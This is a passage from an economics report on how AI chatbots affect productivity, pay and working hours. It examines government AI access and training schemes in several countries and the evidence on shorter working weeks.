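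Gains are also smaller in ordinary work than in experiments, with Danish users saving about 3% of their hours on average, compared with 15% or more in experiments. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that researchers chose occupations that suit chatbots particularly well. The typical Danish user also opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and spent 5% to 6% of their hours using it on those days. Many also worked without the support that experiments usually provide. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* links larger reported gains to managers' support and to tools that fit a company's existing systems.

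Beginners can gain speed from AI at work only if they are hired. Employment of people early in their careers has fallen in several occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Denmark. In Denmark, their share of jobs in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of about 8%. The share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI use at those workplaces could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall. Firms may still have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later, and comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would miss that.

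### From saved time to pay

A worker who finishes a task faster earns more only if the employer shares the benefit or another employer offers higher pay. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that workers receive as higher pay. In a 2025 draft, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that it is 3% to 7% for chatbots, with the higher figure for workers whose employers encouraged their use. A user who earns $1,000 a week and saves 2.8% of their hours, the average in the draft, saves time worth $28 and would receive between 84 cents and about $2 of that in pay.

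Humlum and Vestergaard got this estimate by asking users how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots had changed their earnings, then measuring how the reported change in earnings rose with the reported time saved. Both answers are guesses, and random errors in them may have pulled the estimate towards zero, as in the Korean comparison of time saved with output. People who exaggerate both answers would push it up. In the draft, Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution because the payroll records are not precise enough to confirm such a small figure.

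The 2026 version no longer gives the estimate in its main text. In that version, users put the effect of chatbots on their own pay at between 0% and 0.5% on average, depending on occupation and employer. The payroll records rule out an average rise in earnings of more than 2%. Users saved about 3% of their hours, so they could have received anywhere from none to about two-thirds of the value of the time they saved. The estimates for separate occupations are less precise, but none shows a significant effect on earnings, whether pay is set centrally, as for teachers, or negotiated individually, as for software developers.

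Estimates of pass-through for other productivity gains are usually somewhat higher. The 2025 draft cites a range of 5% to 15% for gains that affect a whole firm, and a Swedish study that found 10% for such gains and 26% for gains specific to one worker. In a fully competitive labour market, the difference between the two kinds of gain would be larger. A worker who was good with chatbots could take that skill to another employer, so their pay would rise by the full gain, while the firm would keep any gain from its own system.

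The Danish answers show the opposite pattern, with higher pass-through where employers promoted the tools. Users who adopt chatbots on their own may not want to tell a manager how much time they save, which makes it hard to use those savings to ask for a raise. Saving time on one task may also add little to what the firm sells unless managers reorganise the rest of the work. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some people value easier or more interesting work enough to accept unchanged pay, and that some users overestimate their savings. The evidence doesn't show which explanation matters most, but the first two would leave employers more room to raise pay than the other two.

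### Changing occupation

The Danish records do show one group of users whose earnings grew quickly. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT appeared, and no such gap had opened up before then. The link was clearest among IT support staff and also appeared to some extent among office clerks. Workers in both jobs can often choose their own tools and need no formal qualification. There was no link among teachers and accountants, who need years of training. Employers' encouragement made little difference, so these moves seem to depend on what individuals do.

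Between November 2022 and December 2024, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for Danish chatbot users who changed occupation than for other Danes who had jobs in both months. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people move into better-paid work by giving them expertise they lack. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average earnings of all users.

The 12 points do not measure how much AI adds to pay, because the comparison group consists mostly of people who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation for higher pay. A comparison with non-users who made similar moves would be fairer. Moving to a better-paid occupation accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points. Some of the rest may come from longer hours, since someone who went from part-time to full-time work would earn more even at the same hourly rate. The survey also recorded chatbot use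 after most of the moves, so some people may have started using a chatbot because they were new to the job.

The sample also over-represents successful moves. Everyone surveyed was working in one of the 11 exposed occupations in mid-2024, so the sample would include someone who had moved from shop work into IT support, but not someone who had left IT support for a worse job outside those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such losses separately by tracking people employed before chatbots arrived, wherever they went next. Those whose employers later encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to have changed occupation.

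## Would broad access to AI tools and training share the gains?

Several governments now offer people AI tools, or free courses in using them. Ministers usually say they want nobody to fall behind. The economic argument for such schemes is that AI raises what an hour of work earns, so people who have the tools work more, and their extra output wins them a larger share of the market. Everyone else, the argument goes, then loses income or has to work longer to keep it, until they get the tools too.

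### A hundred workers in one market

Suppose that 100 people do the same work for the same pay and sell what they make in a single market. They could be freelance translators who each work 40 hours a week. AI makes 20 of them 30% more productive, so total output rises from 100 to 106 (80 + 20 × 1.3). Buyers will take the extra 6% only at a lower price. If E is the elasticity of demand, the new price as a share of the old one is

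(new output ÷ old output)^(−1/E)

With an elasticity of 2, the price falls to 1.06^(−1/2), or 0.971. The 80 people without AI sell as much as before and earn 2.9% less. The 20 with AI sell 1.3 times as much per hour at the lower price, so their hourly pay rises by 26%.

If the 20 workers with the tools also work 44 hours a week, output reaches 108.6 and the others' hourly pay falls by 4.0%. If all 100 have the tools and work 40 hours, output is 130 and the price falls by 12%, but everyone's hourly pay rises by 14%. The table shows the change in hourly pay in each case, and also for two markets where buyers respond less to price.

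| Who has the tools | Elasticity 2: the 20 | Elasticity 2: the other 80 | Elasticity 1: the 20 | Elasticity 1: the other 80 | Elasticity 0.5: the 20 | Elasticity 0.5: the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20, working 40 hours | +26% | −2.9% | +23% | −5.7% | +16% | −11% |
| The 20, working 44 hours | +25% | −4.0% | +20% | −7.9% | +10% | −15% |
| All 100, working 40 hours | +14% | +14% | 0% | 0% | −23% | −23% |

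With an elasticity of 2, the argument for access works well. The 80 workers go from a loss to a 14% gain. The 20 early users give up almost half of their raise, so they have some reason not to share what they know.

With an elasticity of 1, universal access returns everyone's pay to where it started, and buyers get the whole gain through a 23% lower price. The 80 are still better off than when they were the only ones without AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, they lose 11% when only 20 people have the tools and 23% when everyone does, because buyers want little more of the product even at a much lower price. Each of them would still want the tools, since a person with AI always earns 30% more per hour than a person without it. In such a market the tools would probably spread without a public scheme, and a scheme would mostly speed up the fall in price. Some workers would then leave for other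 jobs, which the example ignores.

People without the tools could also work longer. In the market with an elasticity of 2, where the 20 work 44 hours, the other 80 would each have to work about 42.7 hours to keep their old weekly income. That is more than the 41.7 hours needed to offset a 4% pay cut, because their own extra output pushes the price down further.

### Does the evidence support each step?

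In the example, workers receive everything the market pays for their output, which is true of freelancers but not of employees. In a 2025 draft, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that 3% to 7% of the productivity gains from chatbots passed through to wages. At that rate, an employee who became 30% more productive would get a raise of 0.9% to 2.1%, not 26%.

A 30% gain is also far more than most users report. If 45 of the 100 people use AI (the current American share) and each becomes 5.3% more productive, as in the ten-person firm, users' hourly pay rises by 4.1% and everyone else's falls by 1.2%. Universal access would then give everyone a 2.6% raise, which is worth having but is about the size of one ordinary annual pay rise.

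The claim that people with the tools work more is doubtful, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Of the 4.0% that the 80 lose, 2.9 points come from the higher productivity of the 20 with the tools and only 1.1 from their longer hours. By the translator's formula, the 20 would choose about 41.9 hours if the income effect were weak (s = 0.5) and 38.7 if it were strong (s = 1.5). They would work between 44 and 45 hours only if they expected their advantage to be temporary and could save the money. Even if they cut their week to 38.7 hours, the 80 would still lose 2.5%.

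For the same reason, universal access would change the length of the working week only slightly. If all 100 people had the tools and could choose their hours, they would work about 41.0 hours a week in the first case and 39.2 in the second.

The weakest step is the third, that people with AI take customers from people without it. If pay worked as it does in the example, Danish users who saved 3% of their time would have seen their pay rise about 3% relative to non-users. The payroll records rule out an average gap of more than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not add hours faster than others either, although they could have produced more in the same hours. In the Korean survey, people who saved more time did not report more output. So up to 2025 there is little sign that workers without AI were losing ground to those with it. This may still happen as the tools improve, probably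 to freelancers before employees, but a government that acts now would be relying on a forecast.

The fourth step assumes that people who get the tools will use them and gain from them, which depends on how the schemes work.

### What governments are offering

Since 16 September 2026, Singapore has given six months' free use of a paid AI service to citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 approved AI courses, according to *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* (Tan, 2026). About 30 training providers run the courses, and the tools on offer include ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Manus AI and Microsoft 365 Personal. *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub* (Oh, 2026) reports that smaller firms can also get money towards redesigning jobs. This funding may affect hours more than the subscriptions do, because saving time on one task often makes little difference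 to hours until managers reorganise the rest.

Singapore's Ministry of Manpower explained how it will judge the scheme in its *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026). It will track how many people take up the subscriptions, how they use them, and whether they keep using AI during the six months and afterwards. It may also survey users about their confidence. The ministry did not mention pay or working hours, so it could call the scheme a success if many people used the tools, even if they got no higher pay or shorter hours.

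Malta went further on price and asked for less in return. Its terms, which the Government of Malta (2026) published in May, offer a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot to anyone who completes a course of about two hours. The course is open to citizens and residents with an electronic identity account, including school pupils, according to MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*. (MDIA is the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs the programme.)

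Take-up was quick at first. BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete ‘AI for Everyone’ programme since its launch* reports that more than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks and just over half of them finished it. By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, a report in the Maltese newspaper Illum. Between 5% and 6% of the population therefore finished the course in about half a year. The figures do not show how many of the 32,000 already used AI at work, or how many use it more now.

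It is hard to tell from outside the government what this cost, because the minister responsible, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the contract with OpenAI, saying it contains commercially sensitive information. He did offer to let one opposition member read it in confidence. ChatGPT Plus normally costs 23 euros a month, according to Heise's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*. If all 32,000 had chosen it and the government had paid full price for a year, the bill would be just under 9 million euros. The government presumably paid less because it was buying in bulk.

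Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026) describes a $13 million government programme with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. It targets a million college and university students, who can take a free three-hour course, and also aims to reach 50,000 schoolteachers by 2031. A separate course for the general public was due to start on 4 December 2026 through community organisations. If the programme reaches everyone it targets, it will cost about $12 a person. The institute's earlier programme already included 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students, so if the government counts everyone enrolled at a member institution, it could come close to its target before many students have started the course.

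Britain has put most of its money into firms. In June 2026 the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* announced more than £200 million. Of this, £100 million goes to Bridge AI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps them with skills. Another £53 million is for new initiatives to spread AI, including local Tech Towns programmes, and each of the government's AI Growth Zones gets £5 million for nearby businesses and workers.

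A separate programme offers British workers free courses and aims to train 10 million people by 2030, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). Technology companies provide much of the training, and OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) puts their number at 23. By June 2026, people had completed 1.7 million courses. But one person can complete several, and the shortest take less than 20 minutes, according to Digitalisation World's *UK expands AI programme to hone workforce skills*. The number of workers who have learned something useful could therefore be much lower than 1.7 million.

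| Scheme | What people get | Condition | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Six months of a paid AI tool | Attend an approved course; citizens aged 18 and over | More than 200 courses |
| Malta | One year of ChatGPT Plus or Copilot | Finish a two-hour online course | About 32,000 finished by November 2026 |
| Canada | Three-hour course | Attend a member college or university | Target of one million students |
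| Britain | Short online courses | None for most courses | 1.7 million courses completed by June 2026 |
| Malaysia | Free AI subscription | Aged 18 to 30 | 100,000 places |

Malaysia's free AI subscription scheme (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026) gives priority to young people, who probably need it least. In South Korea, workers in their twenties already used AI far more than those in their fifties. If Malaysia is similar, many of the 100,000 subscriptions will go to people who would have used AI anyway. The scheme could still give them better tools, or help those looking for their first job.

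### What companies and unions propose

OpenAI (2026) argued for broad access when it announced the Maltese scheme, comparing AI with electricity and saying it wanted to turn intelligence into "a global utility" that people could use as much as they needed. Governments did bring electricity to remote homes at public expense, so the comparison gives some support to subsidies. It gives less reason to expect shorter hours, since British housewives in fully electrified houses still worked almost 50 hours a week in 1935. OpenAI also gains from any scheme that brings its product to new users, and a free year is a common way to win customers.

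Some companies provide access themselves. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, is running a two-year programme with OpenAI for its drivers, riders and merchants in Singapore. The programme includes free ChatGPT subscriptions, which let people build working products without knowing how to code. About 50 female drivers and delivery riders attended the first workshop, according to *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers, merchants* (Koh, 2026).

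Gig driving is a good test of the access argument because a chatbot can't shorten a taxi ride or make an hour on the road yield more. Any gain has to come from a different activity, such as the driver's own small business. The business might let her leave driving for something better, or it might lengthen her week if she drives all day and works on it in the evening. Gig workers also have no employer to pay for the hours they spend learning.

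NTUC, Singapore's trade union federation, refunds half of what members spend on approved AI subscriptions, up to S$250 a year for those under 40 and S$500 for those aged 40 and over, according to Heicoders Academy, a training company whose courses qualify for union support. Heicoders estimates that two or three subscriptions cost $600 to $900 a year, so older members could recover half of that, while younger members would reach their limit. Members must first complete an approved course, and the refund covers 21 tools, according to Vertical Institute's *Claude AI Subsidy Singapore*. Both companies sell such courses, so they have an interest in making the offer sound attractive.

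Unlike the national schemes, the federation's scheme favours an age group that uses AI less, by giving it a higher limit, and deters members from claiming for tools they don't intend to use, by making them pay half. The drawback is that members on low wages must still find their half of the price, and must pay before they can claim. Non-members are not eligible, which is presumably part of the scheme's appeal for a union.

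British unions have asked for, or at least been promised, influence as well as training courses. A partnership the UK government announced in June is meant to give workers a say in how their employers introduce AI. This could include questions that an AI subscription leaves open, such as whether targets rise when people finish early. The announcement gives no detail on how much power workers would have if an employer disagreed.

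### What trials can tell us

Nobody can yet judge the national schemes by their results. Singapore and Malta opened theirs to everyone eligible at once, so there is no similar group without access for comparison. Malaysia could still award its places by lottery if more than 100,000 people apply, then compare winners with losers after a year. Elsewhere, officials could send reminders to a random half of those eligible and check whether the extra take-up changed earnings or hours.

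Trials of free tools inside firms give a rough idea of take-up. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment with 7,137 workers, giving people a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. So it took almost three licences to add one regular user, even though these were office workers with an obvious use for the product. If Maltese subscriptions worked the same way, each additional regular user would cost about 770 euros a year at list price.

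The Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for small business owners is more worrying for the access argument, because equal access to the tool widened the gap between successful owners and struggling ones.

Short training can also backfire. In Dell'Acqua's experiment with management consultants, some of those given AI also got a short introduction to using it well. On the task that the AI tended to get wrong, they did worse than those given only the AI. The training may have made them more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Most national courses last two or three hours, and both Malta and Canada say that theirs cover AI's risks as well as its uses. It is unclear whether that is enough, but testing it would be inexpensive.

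Older retraining programmes have a longer but mixed record. The research firm Mathematica evaluated the US Workforce Investment Act by randomly assigning job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Counselling raised earnings, but adding money for training did not raise them further, at least in the first 30 months. Many people who didn't get the money found training elsewhere, which narrowed the difference between the groups.

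Programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry have done much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes for low-wage workers. The programmes screened applicants, taught skills that local employers wanted and helped people find work afterwards. Earnings rose by more than a tenth in the weaker cases and around a third in the strongest, mainly because participants got into better-paid jobs.

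In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who received retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

These programmes lasted months and often cost thousands of dollars a person, so they are weak evidence about a two-hour course. Their results suggest that training raises pay when it leads to a specific better job, and that the benefit fades. On that evidence, small schemes are the most likely to affect earnings.

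The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) describes four projects in Barnsley, a former mining town in northern England, that share just over £800,000. One will help 140 people, most aged 40 or over, use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. Another will train 100 residents, including women returning to work. If the four projects shared the money equally, the first would cost about £1,400 a person and the second £2,000, more than a hundred times what Canada plans to spend on each student. There are no results yet, and with groups this small, only a large effect would be detectable.

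The UK's official advice on AI training does not come from trials either. *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026) draws on 23 workshops with around 150 organisations, ten case studies and a survey of 536 employers. It concludes that training should be practical, easy to reach, part of everyday work, divided into short modules, able to spread through an organisation and regularly updated. These suggestions are sensible, but they reflect what employers and trainers believe works. Skills England's *Supporting case studies*, published with the report, explains why the cases are only illustrative.

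### Who holds the tools, and who pays for the time

Ameen found that employers were interested in training but short of capacity, and that they pointed to lack of time, pressure on staff, cost and unclear courses. If they are right, making courses free removes one of the smaller obstacles. Slater's *AI skills at work* (2026), written for the government agency Skills England, likewise advises employers to build learning into everyday work and give staff time to try things.

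Training time costs employers little compared with what they could gain. In the ten-person firm, where pay is $40 an hour, a two-hour course in paid time costs $80 a person. If AI then saves each person two hours a week, the firm recovers the cost in a week. Twenty hours of training would take ten weeks to pay back. Employers may still hold back because the savings are uncertain and may come as slack that doesn't benefit the firm, and because staff can take general skills to a competitor. The risk of losing trained staff is the usual economic argument for public funding, since an employer doesn't get the full benefit of training its own people.

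When employers do not pay for training time, workers train in their own time. Training for an employer counts as hours worked, so an employee who takes a course for her job on a Sunday works a longer week. Parents and people with two jobs are least able to do this, so a free evening course will tend to reach people who already have time to spare. A scheme that paid employers for the training hours, or required them to release staff, would cost more per person but reach people with less free time.

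Who gains also depends on whether the worker or the employer controls the tool. Workers can take their own subscriptions to the next job and, if they use them privately, keep the time they save. But many employers restrict what staff may put into outside software, and a personal account lacks access to the company's documents. An employer's own system fits the work better, and in Denmark use was highest where employers provided a chatbot, encouraged its use and trained staff. The employer can then also see more of what each person does with the system and raise targets to match.

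The best argument for worker-held tools and skills is that they can improve workers' alternatives to their current jobs. In the earlier example, the employee whose output rises by 20% works a longer week if her alternatives stay the same and a shorter one if they improve enough. Skills that other employers will pay for improve her alternatives, but skill with one firm's system does not. A six-month subscription is too short to make much difference by itself, so any lasting effect must come from what people learn.

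Portable training accounts apply the same idea by giving the money to the worker. Every Singaporean aged 25 or over has S$500 of non-expiring credit for approved courses, according to SMU Academy, the training arm of Singapore Management University. In November 2025 a member of parliament asked whether people could spend it on AI subscriptions. The Ministry of Education replied in *Expanding SkillsFuture Credit Eligibility for Subscription to AI Productivity Tools* (2025) that they could use it for AI courses, some of which include paid tools.

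Many people don't use such accounts. The Her World magazine article *Don’t let your SkillsFuture credit go to waste* reports that 70% of those eligible had not yet used an additional S$500 that was due to expire at the end of 2025. The final share was probably lower, since some people will have spent the money in the last weeks. Still, the figure suggests that money was not the main obstacle for most people. An account gives workers control, but leaves each of them to find a course, judge whether it is any good and make time for it.

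Governments can also target schemes at people who would otherwise go without. Age is easy to check, and surveys support a higher subsidy for older workers because they use AI less. Income is a poorer guide, because the link between income and AI use in South Korea disappeared after adjusting for education and occupation. Targeting by occupation would reach receptionists and bank tellers, who use AI much less than their exposure suggests. It would do little for cleaners and animal caretakers, since the tools don't help with most of their tasks. These workers would gain mainly from lower prices for what others produce. In Malay Mail (2026), a Singaporean minister said the government would keep looking for ways to include older and lower-income workers, which suggests that he did not expect the free subscriptions to reach enough of them.

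### Waste, lock-in and skills that date

Part of any subsidy goes to people who would have paid anyway. If 30% of those who claimed a 276-euro subscription would have bought it, each additional subscriber would cost about 394 euros. The true share is unknown, and could well be higher where claiming requires an online course, since people who finish one are probably already keen to use the tool. People who would have paid still gain the price of a subscription, but they are disproportionately educated and well paid. Asking claimants to pay half, as the Singaporean unions do, would reduce the cost and deter people who don't intend to use the tool, but it would also deter some people on low wages. Restricting free subscriptions to people who have not paid for one in the past year would help more, if providers were willing to check.

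A free period can also tie people to one supplier. Someone who has spent a year building up documents and habits in ChatGPT will find it a nuisance to move, and can then either pay or go back to the free version. Seychell, who led the Maltese course, replies in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* that it does not favour any vendor. That is a fair answer for the course, but the subscriptions that follow come from two companies. Singapore offers more choice but less convenience. A project page by GovTech, the government's technology agency, lists vendors' differing sign-up and redemption processes among the obstacles to running the scheme at scale. Publishing the contracts would let outsiders see whether governments obtained anything in return for the new customers, such as an easy way for users to move their data.

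AI skills may go out of date quickly because the tools change every few months. Skills England's *Insight briefing based on research* describes the training system as too slow for the pace of AI, and a 2024 course on wording prompts would be of limited use to someone who now manages several agents. This is a stronger objection to long qualifications in particular tools than to short courses. Two hours of training that saved even half an hour a week would save as much time as it took within a month, long before it was out of date.

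Forgetting may be the bigger problem. According to GovTech's project page, people who get no follow-up after a course return to their old ways of working before using AI becomes a habit. Regular practice prevents forgetting and keeps skills up to date, and Bick and colleagues found signs that using AI for some tasks makes people more likely to use it for others. This favours spending less on the initial course and more on help in the following months, preferably from colleagues who do the same job.

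The most serious objection is that employers will keep the gains. If a scheme saved a new user earning $1,000 a week 5% of their working time, the pass-through in the Danish draft implies that their pay would rise by between $78 and $182 a year, less than a year of ChatGPT Plus at list price. The employer would get most of the remaining value, unless competition forced it to pass that value on to customers.

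Defenders of access can answer that pass-through is low partly because so few workers can take their skills elsewhere. Danish chatbot users who changed occupation had much faster earnings growth than other Danes, although people who change jobs for better pay would do well in any case. If broad training made it easier to change jobs, employers might have to share more of the gains with those who stayed. That would take years and work best in tight labour markets, which a training scheme does not create. Jiang and colleagues found that the link between AI and longer hours disappeared where employers struggled to fill vacancies.

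Governments could instead attach conditions to the money that goes to firms. Britain's £100 million for Bridge AI is much more than it has spent on the Barnsley courses. A firm that takes public money to adopt AI could agree in return to train staff in paid time, or to negotiate with them over what happens to the hours saved. The conditions would have to be modest, because firms would accept them only if the subsidy were worth more to them than the freedom they gave up. But they would deal directly with who gets the saved time, which neither a subscription nor a course does.

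## Do shorter hours need rules of their own?

Access to AI tools can narrow pay gaps and lengthen the working week at the same time. Suppose one translator earns $30 an hour and a more experienced one earns $50. AI makes the first 30% more productive and the second 5%, and customers keep paying the same price per page. Their hourly pay rises to $39 and $52.50, so the gap shrinks from $20 to $13.50. If the income effect is weak (s = 0.5 in the translator's formula), the first chooses to work 42.2 hours a week instead of 40, and the second 40.4. If it is strong (s = 1.5), they choose 38.5 and 39.7. The gap in hourly pay narrows by the same amount in both cases, so a government could not tell from hourly pay alone whether working hours had risen or fallen.

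Employees have less choice over their hours. If an employee's alternatives to her job don't improve, she may get both a raise and a longer week, and an access programme could count her as a success.

A government that wants shorter weeks can regulate hours directly by starting overtime pay after fewer hours, capping working time or requiring more paid leave. The cost depends mostly on how much productivity has risen.

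### How far the saved time would go

A firm that wants 40 hours' output from a 32-hour week needs 25% more output per hour. Korean AI users save 3.8% of their working time, which is about 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, but the firm would need to save eight. Averaged over all Korean workers, the saving is 1.4%, or 34 minutes a week.

Productivity also grows for other reasons, and the gains add up. The economist Dean Baker, in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast of 1.5% growth a year over the next decade, compared with 2.0% in the 1990s and 2.4% from 1947 to 1973. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would be 25% higher after about 11 years. If workers took the whole gain as time off, they would then work a 32-hour week, but their real weekly pay would not have risen.

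Workers have historically taken much less than the whole productivity gain as free time. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) put the share at 35% to 40% worldwide since 1800. If people still worked the 3,200 hours a year of 1800, they would each produce about €51,000 at today's average output of €16 an hour. They work 2,100 hours and produce about €34,000, so they have given up a little over a third of the possible gain. The table shows how long a 40-hour week would take to reach 32 hours.

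| Annual growth in output per hour | All of the gain taken as time | 35–40% taken as time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 15 years | 47–57 years |
| 2.1% | 11 years | 33–41 years |
| 2.4% | 9 years | 29–36 years |

Countries differ widely in how much of their productivity growth they use to shorten hours. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Schor (2025) calculated that the share since 1973 was less than 8% in the United States, 13% in Britain, and between 25% and 38% in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France.

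### What happened when governments shortened the week

France cut its standard week from 40 to 39 hours in February 1982, a few months after an unexpected change of government. More than 90% of workers kept the same monthly pay, so each hour of their work became more expensive. *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2000) compares people who had worked exactly 40 hours in March 1981 with people who already worked 36 to 39 hours. The first group lost their jobs more often, and estimates of the extra job losses range from 2% to 4%.

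Workers on the minimum wage fared worst. The law protected the monthly pay of existing employees, but firms could pay new recruits for only 39 hours, so they had a reason to replace existing workers. The government had also raised the minimum wage by 5% in 1981, so it is hard to attribute all of these losses to the shorter week.

The larger French reform, from 39 hours to 35, took effect in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, used this delay to compare firms of 22 to 48 employees with firms of 10 to 18. The average week fell by only two hours more in the larger firms, because some of them stayed above 35 hours and some small firms switched early.

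Firms that adopted the 35-hour week could also claim payroll tax cuts, mainly for low-paid staff. To separate the effects of the two policies, Carry and colleagues compared firms with mostly full-time staff, which the shorter week affected more, with firms with more low-paid staff, which gained more from the tax cuts. They estimate that the shorter week alone would have cut employment by 4%. The tax cuts prevented that loss, at a gross cost to the government of 63% of a year's wages for each job saved. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 1.5% to 6.5% for the loss, and the estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to a firm's exposure. But jobs also fell by 4% at firms with many full-time staff and little to gain from the tax cuts, which supports the estimate.

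Portugal provides a cleaner test because it offered no tax cuts. In 1990 unions, employers and the government agreed to shorten the working week from 44 hours to 40 through collective agreements, but most agreements did not do so. In 1996 a new government imposed the change by law, phased it in over two years, and barred firms from cutting monthly pay. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compared firms that had at least one affected worker with firms that had none. Affected firms shortened the week by about 2.5 hours and did not make up the difference with overtime, which cost 50% to 75% more than regular hours. They shrank by hiring less rather than by dismissing people.

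| Reform | Total hours worked | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 39 to 35 hours, with tax cuts | −6% | No change | −1% |
| France, 39 to 35 hours, estimate without tax cuts | −9.5% | −4% | −1.6% |
| Portugal, 44 to 40 hours, by law | −9% | −2% | −4% |
| Portugal, by earlier collective agreement | Lower | No fall | No fall |

Output fell much less than hours in both countries. Sales per hour rose by 4.4% at the affected Portuguese firms. Asai and colleagues think that firms in some industries replaced labour with machinery, while elsewhere workers may have worked more intensely or been less tired.

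The evidence from South Korea is more favourable still. The country cut its working week from 44 hours to 40 in stages between 2004 and 2011, with the timing set by establishment size and industry. In *When Less is More*, Park and Park (2019) compared factories before and after the change reached them and found that hours per worker fell but output per worker rose. In *The Impact of a Workweek Reduction on Labor Productivity*, they put the gain at 1.5% in factories with ten or more employees and tentatively credited better-organised production. Factories can often reorganise shifts, so this result may not apply to a hospital ward or a shop.

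Most of the evidence does not support the old hope that shorter weeks create jobs by sharing out the work. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, compared industries more and less exposed to five European reforms between 1995 and 2007, and found shorter hours, higher hourly pay and no rise in employment. Estevão and Sá (2008) found that the 35-hour week left total employment unchanged and increased turnover, because firms shed workers who had become more expensive. One study of Portugal is an exception, finding faster job growth in the local labour markets that the reform affected most.

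These reforms raised the cost of an hour of work before anything had made that hour more productive. With AI, the productivity gain could come first. The ten-person firm could then move to 38 hours at the same pay and be no worse off than before AI. Cutting the week further would start to raise the cost of an hour without a matching gain in productivity, as in France and Portugal.

### Four-day weeks in firms that volunteered

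Many companies have tried a four-day week without a law requiring it. They usually offer the same terms as Perpetual Guardian did, full pay for the same output in 80% of the hours, which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* calls "100–80–100".

Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest study of such trials in 2025. It covered almost 3,000 employees at 141 organisations in six countries over six months, along with 12 companies that kept their normal week, according to the Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*. Employees on the shorter week slept better and reported less burnout, higher job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Ahart (2025) adds in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that well-being was still high 12 months after the trials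 began. More than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week, Fan told Common Dreams.

People worked only about five hours less a week on average, according to HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says*. Keeping output the same after a cut of that size from a 40-hour week would take 14% more output per hour, rather than the 25% needed for a 32-hour week. People whose week shrank by eight hours or more reported the largest benefits. More time off may help more, or the firms that found it easiest to free a whole day may also have been better places to work.

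The companies chose to take part, so those that expected a four-day week to disrupt their schedules were unlikely to sign up. Most were small and in English-speaking countries. Employees rated their own well-being and performance, and those who hoped to keep the extra day off had a reason to give high ratings. The researchers call for randomised trials. Whether firms volunteer can greatly affect the results. In Portugal, firms that had shortened the week by agreement lost neither jobs nor sales, while firms that the law forced to shorten it lost both, probably because the firms that could do so cheaply had already done it.

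The wider research on health has similar limits. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 studies since 2014 of shorter hours at full pay in Western countries. Seven came from Sweden, and five of those analysed the same group of workers. Only two studies assigned workplaces at random. Every study that measured work-life balance found an improvement, and most found better mental health. Several also found that women spent much of the extra time on housework and care.

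The results for manual workers are less encouraging. At the French energy companies EDF and GDF, the 35-hour week was associated with worse self-rated health among blue-collar staff, possibly because they had to do the same work in less time. Cazes, in a review for the OECD, concludes that shorter normal hours usually improve well-being if work does not become more intense. This condition matters for AI because staff at the company the Berkeley researchers studied were already writing prompts during pauses in their work.

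### Proposals that tie shorter hours to AI

Several economists see a shorter week as the natural answer to an AI boom. Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (*You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*, 2026) that working hours have fallen since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment, and that a further fall would be welcome. A three-day week would cut total work by as much as 40% unemployment, but it would spread the cut over everybody. Tabarrok's comparison shows why the choice matters, but not how society would get the three-day week.

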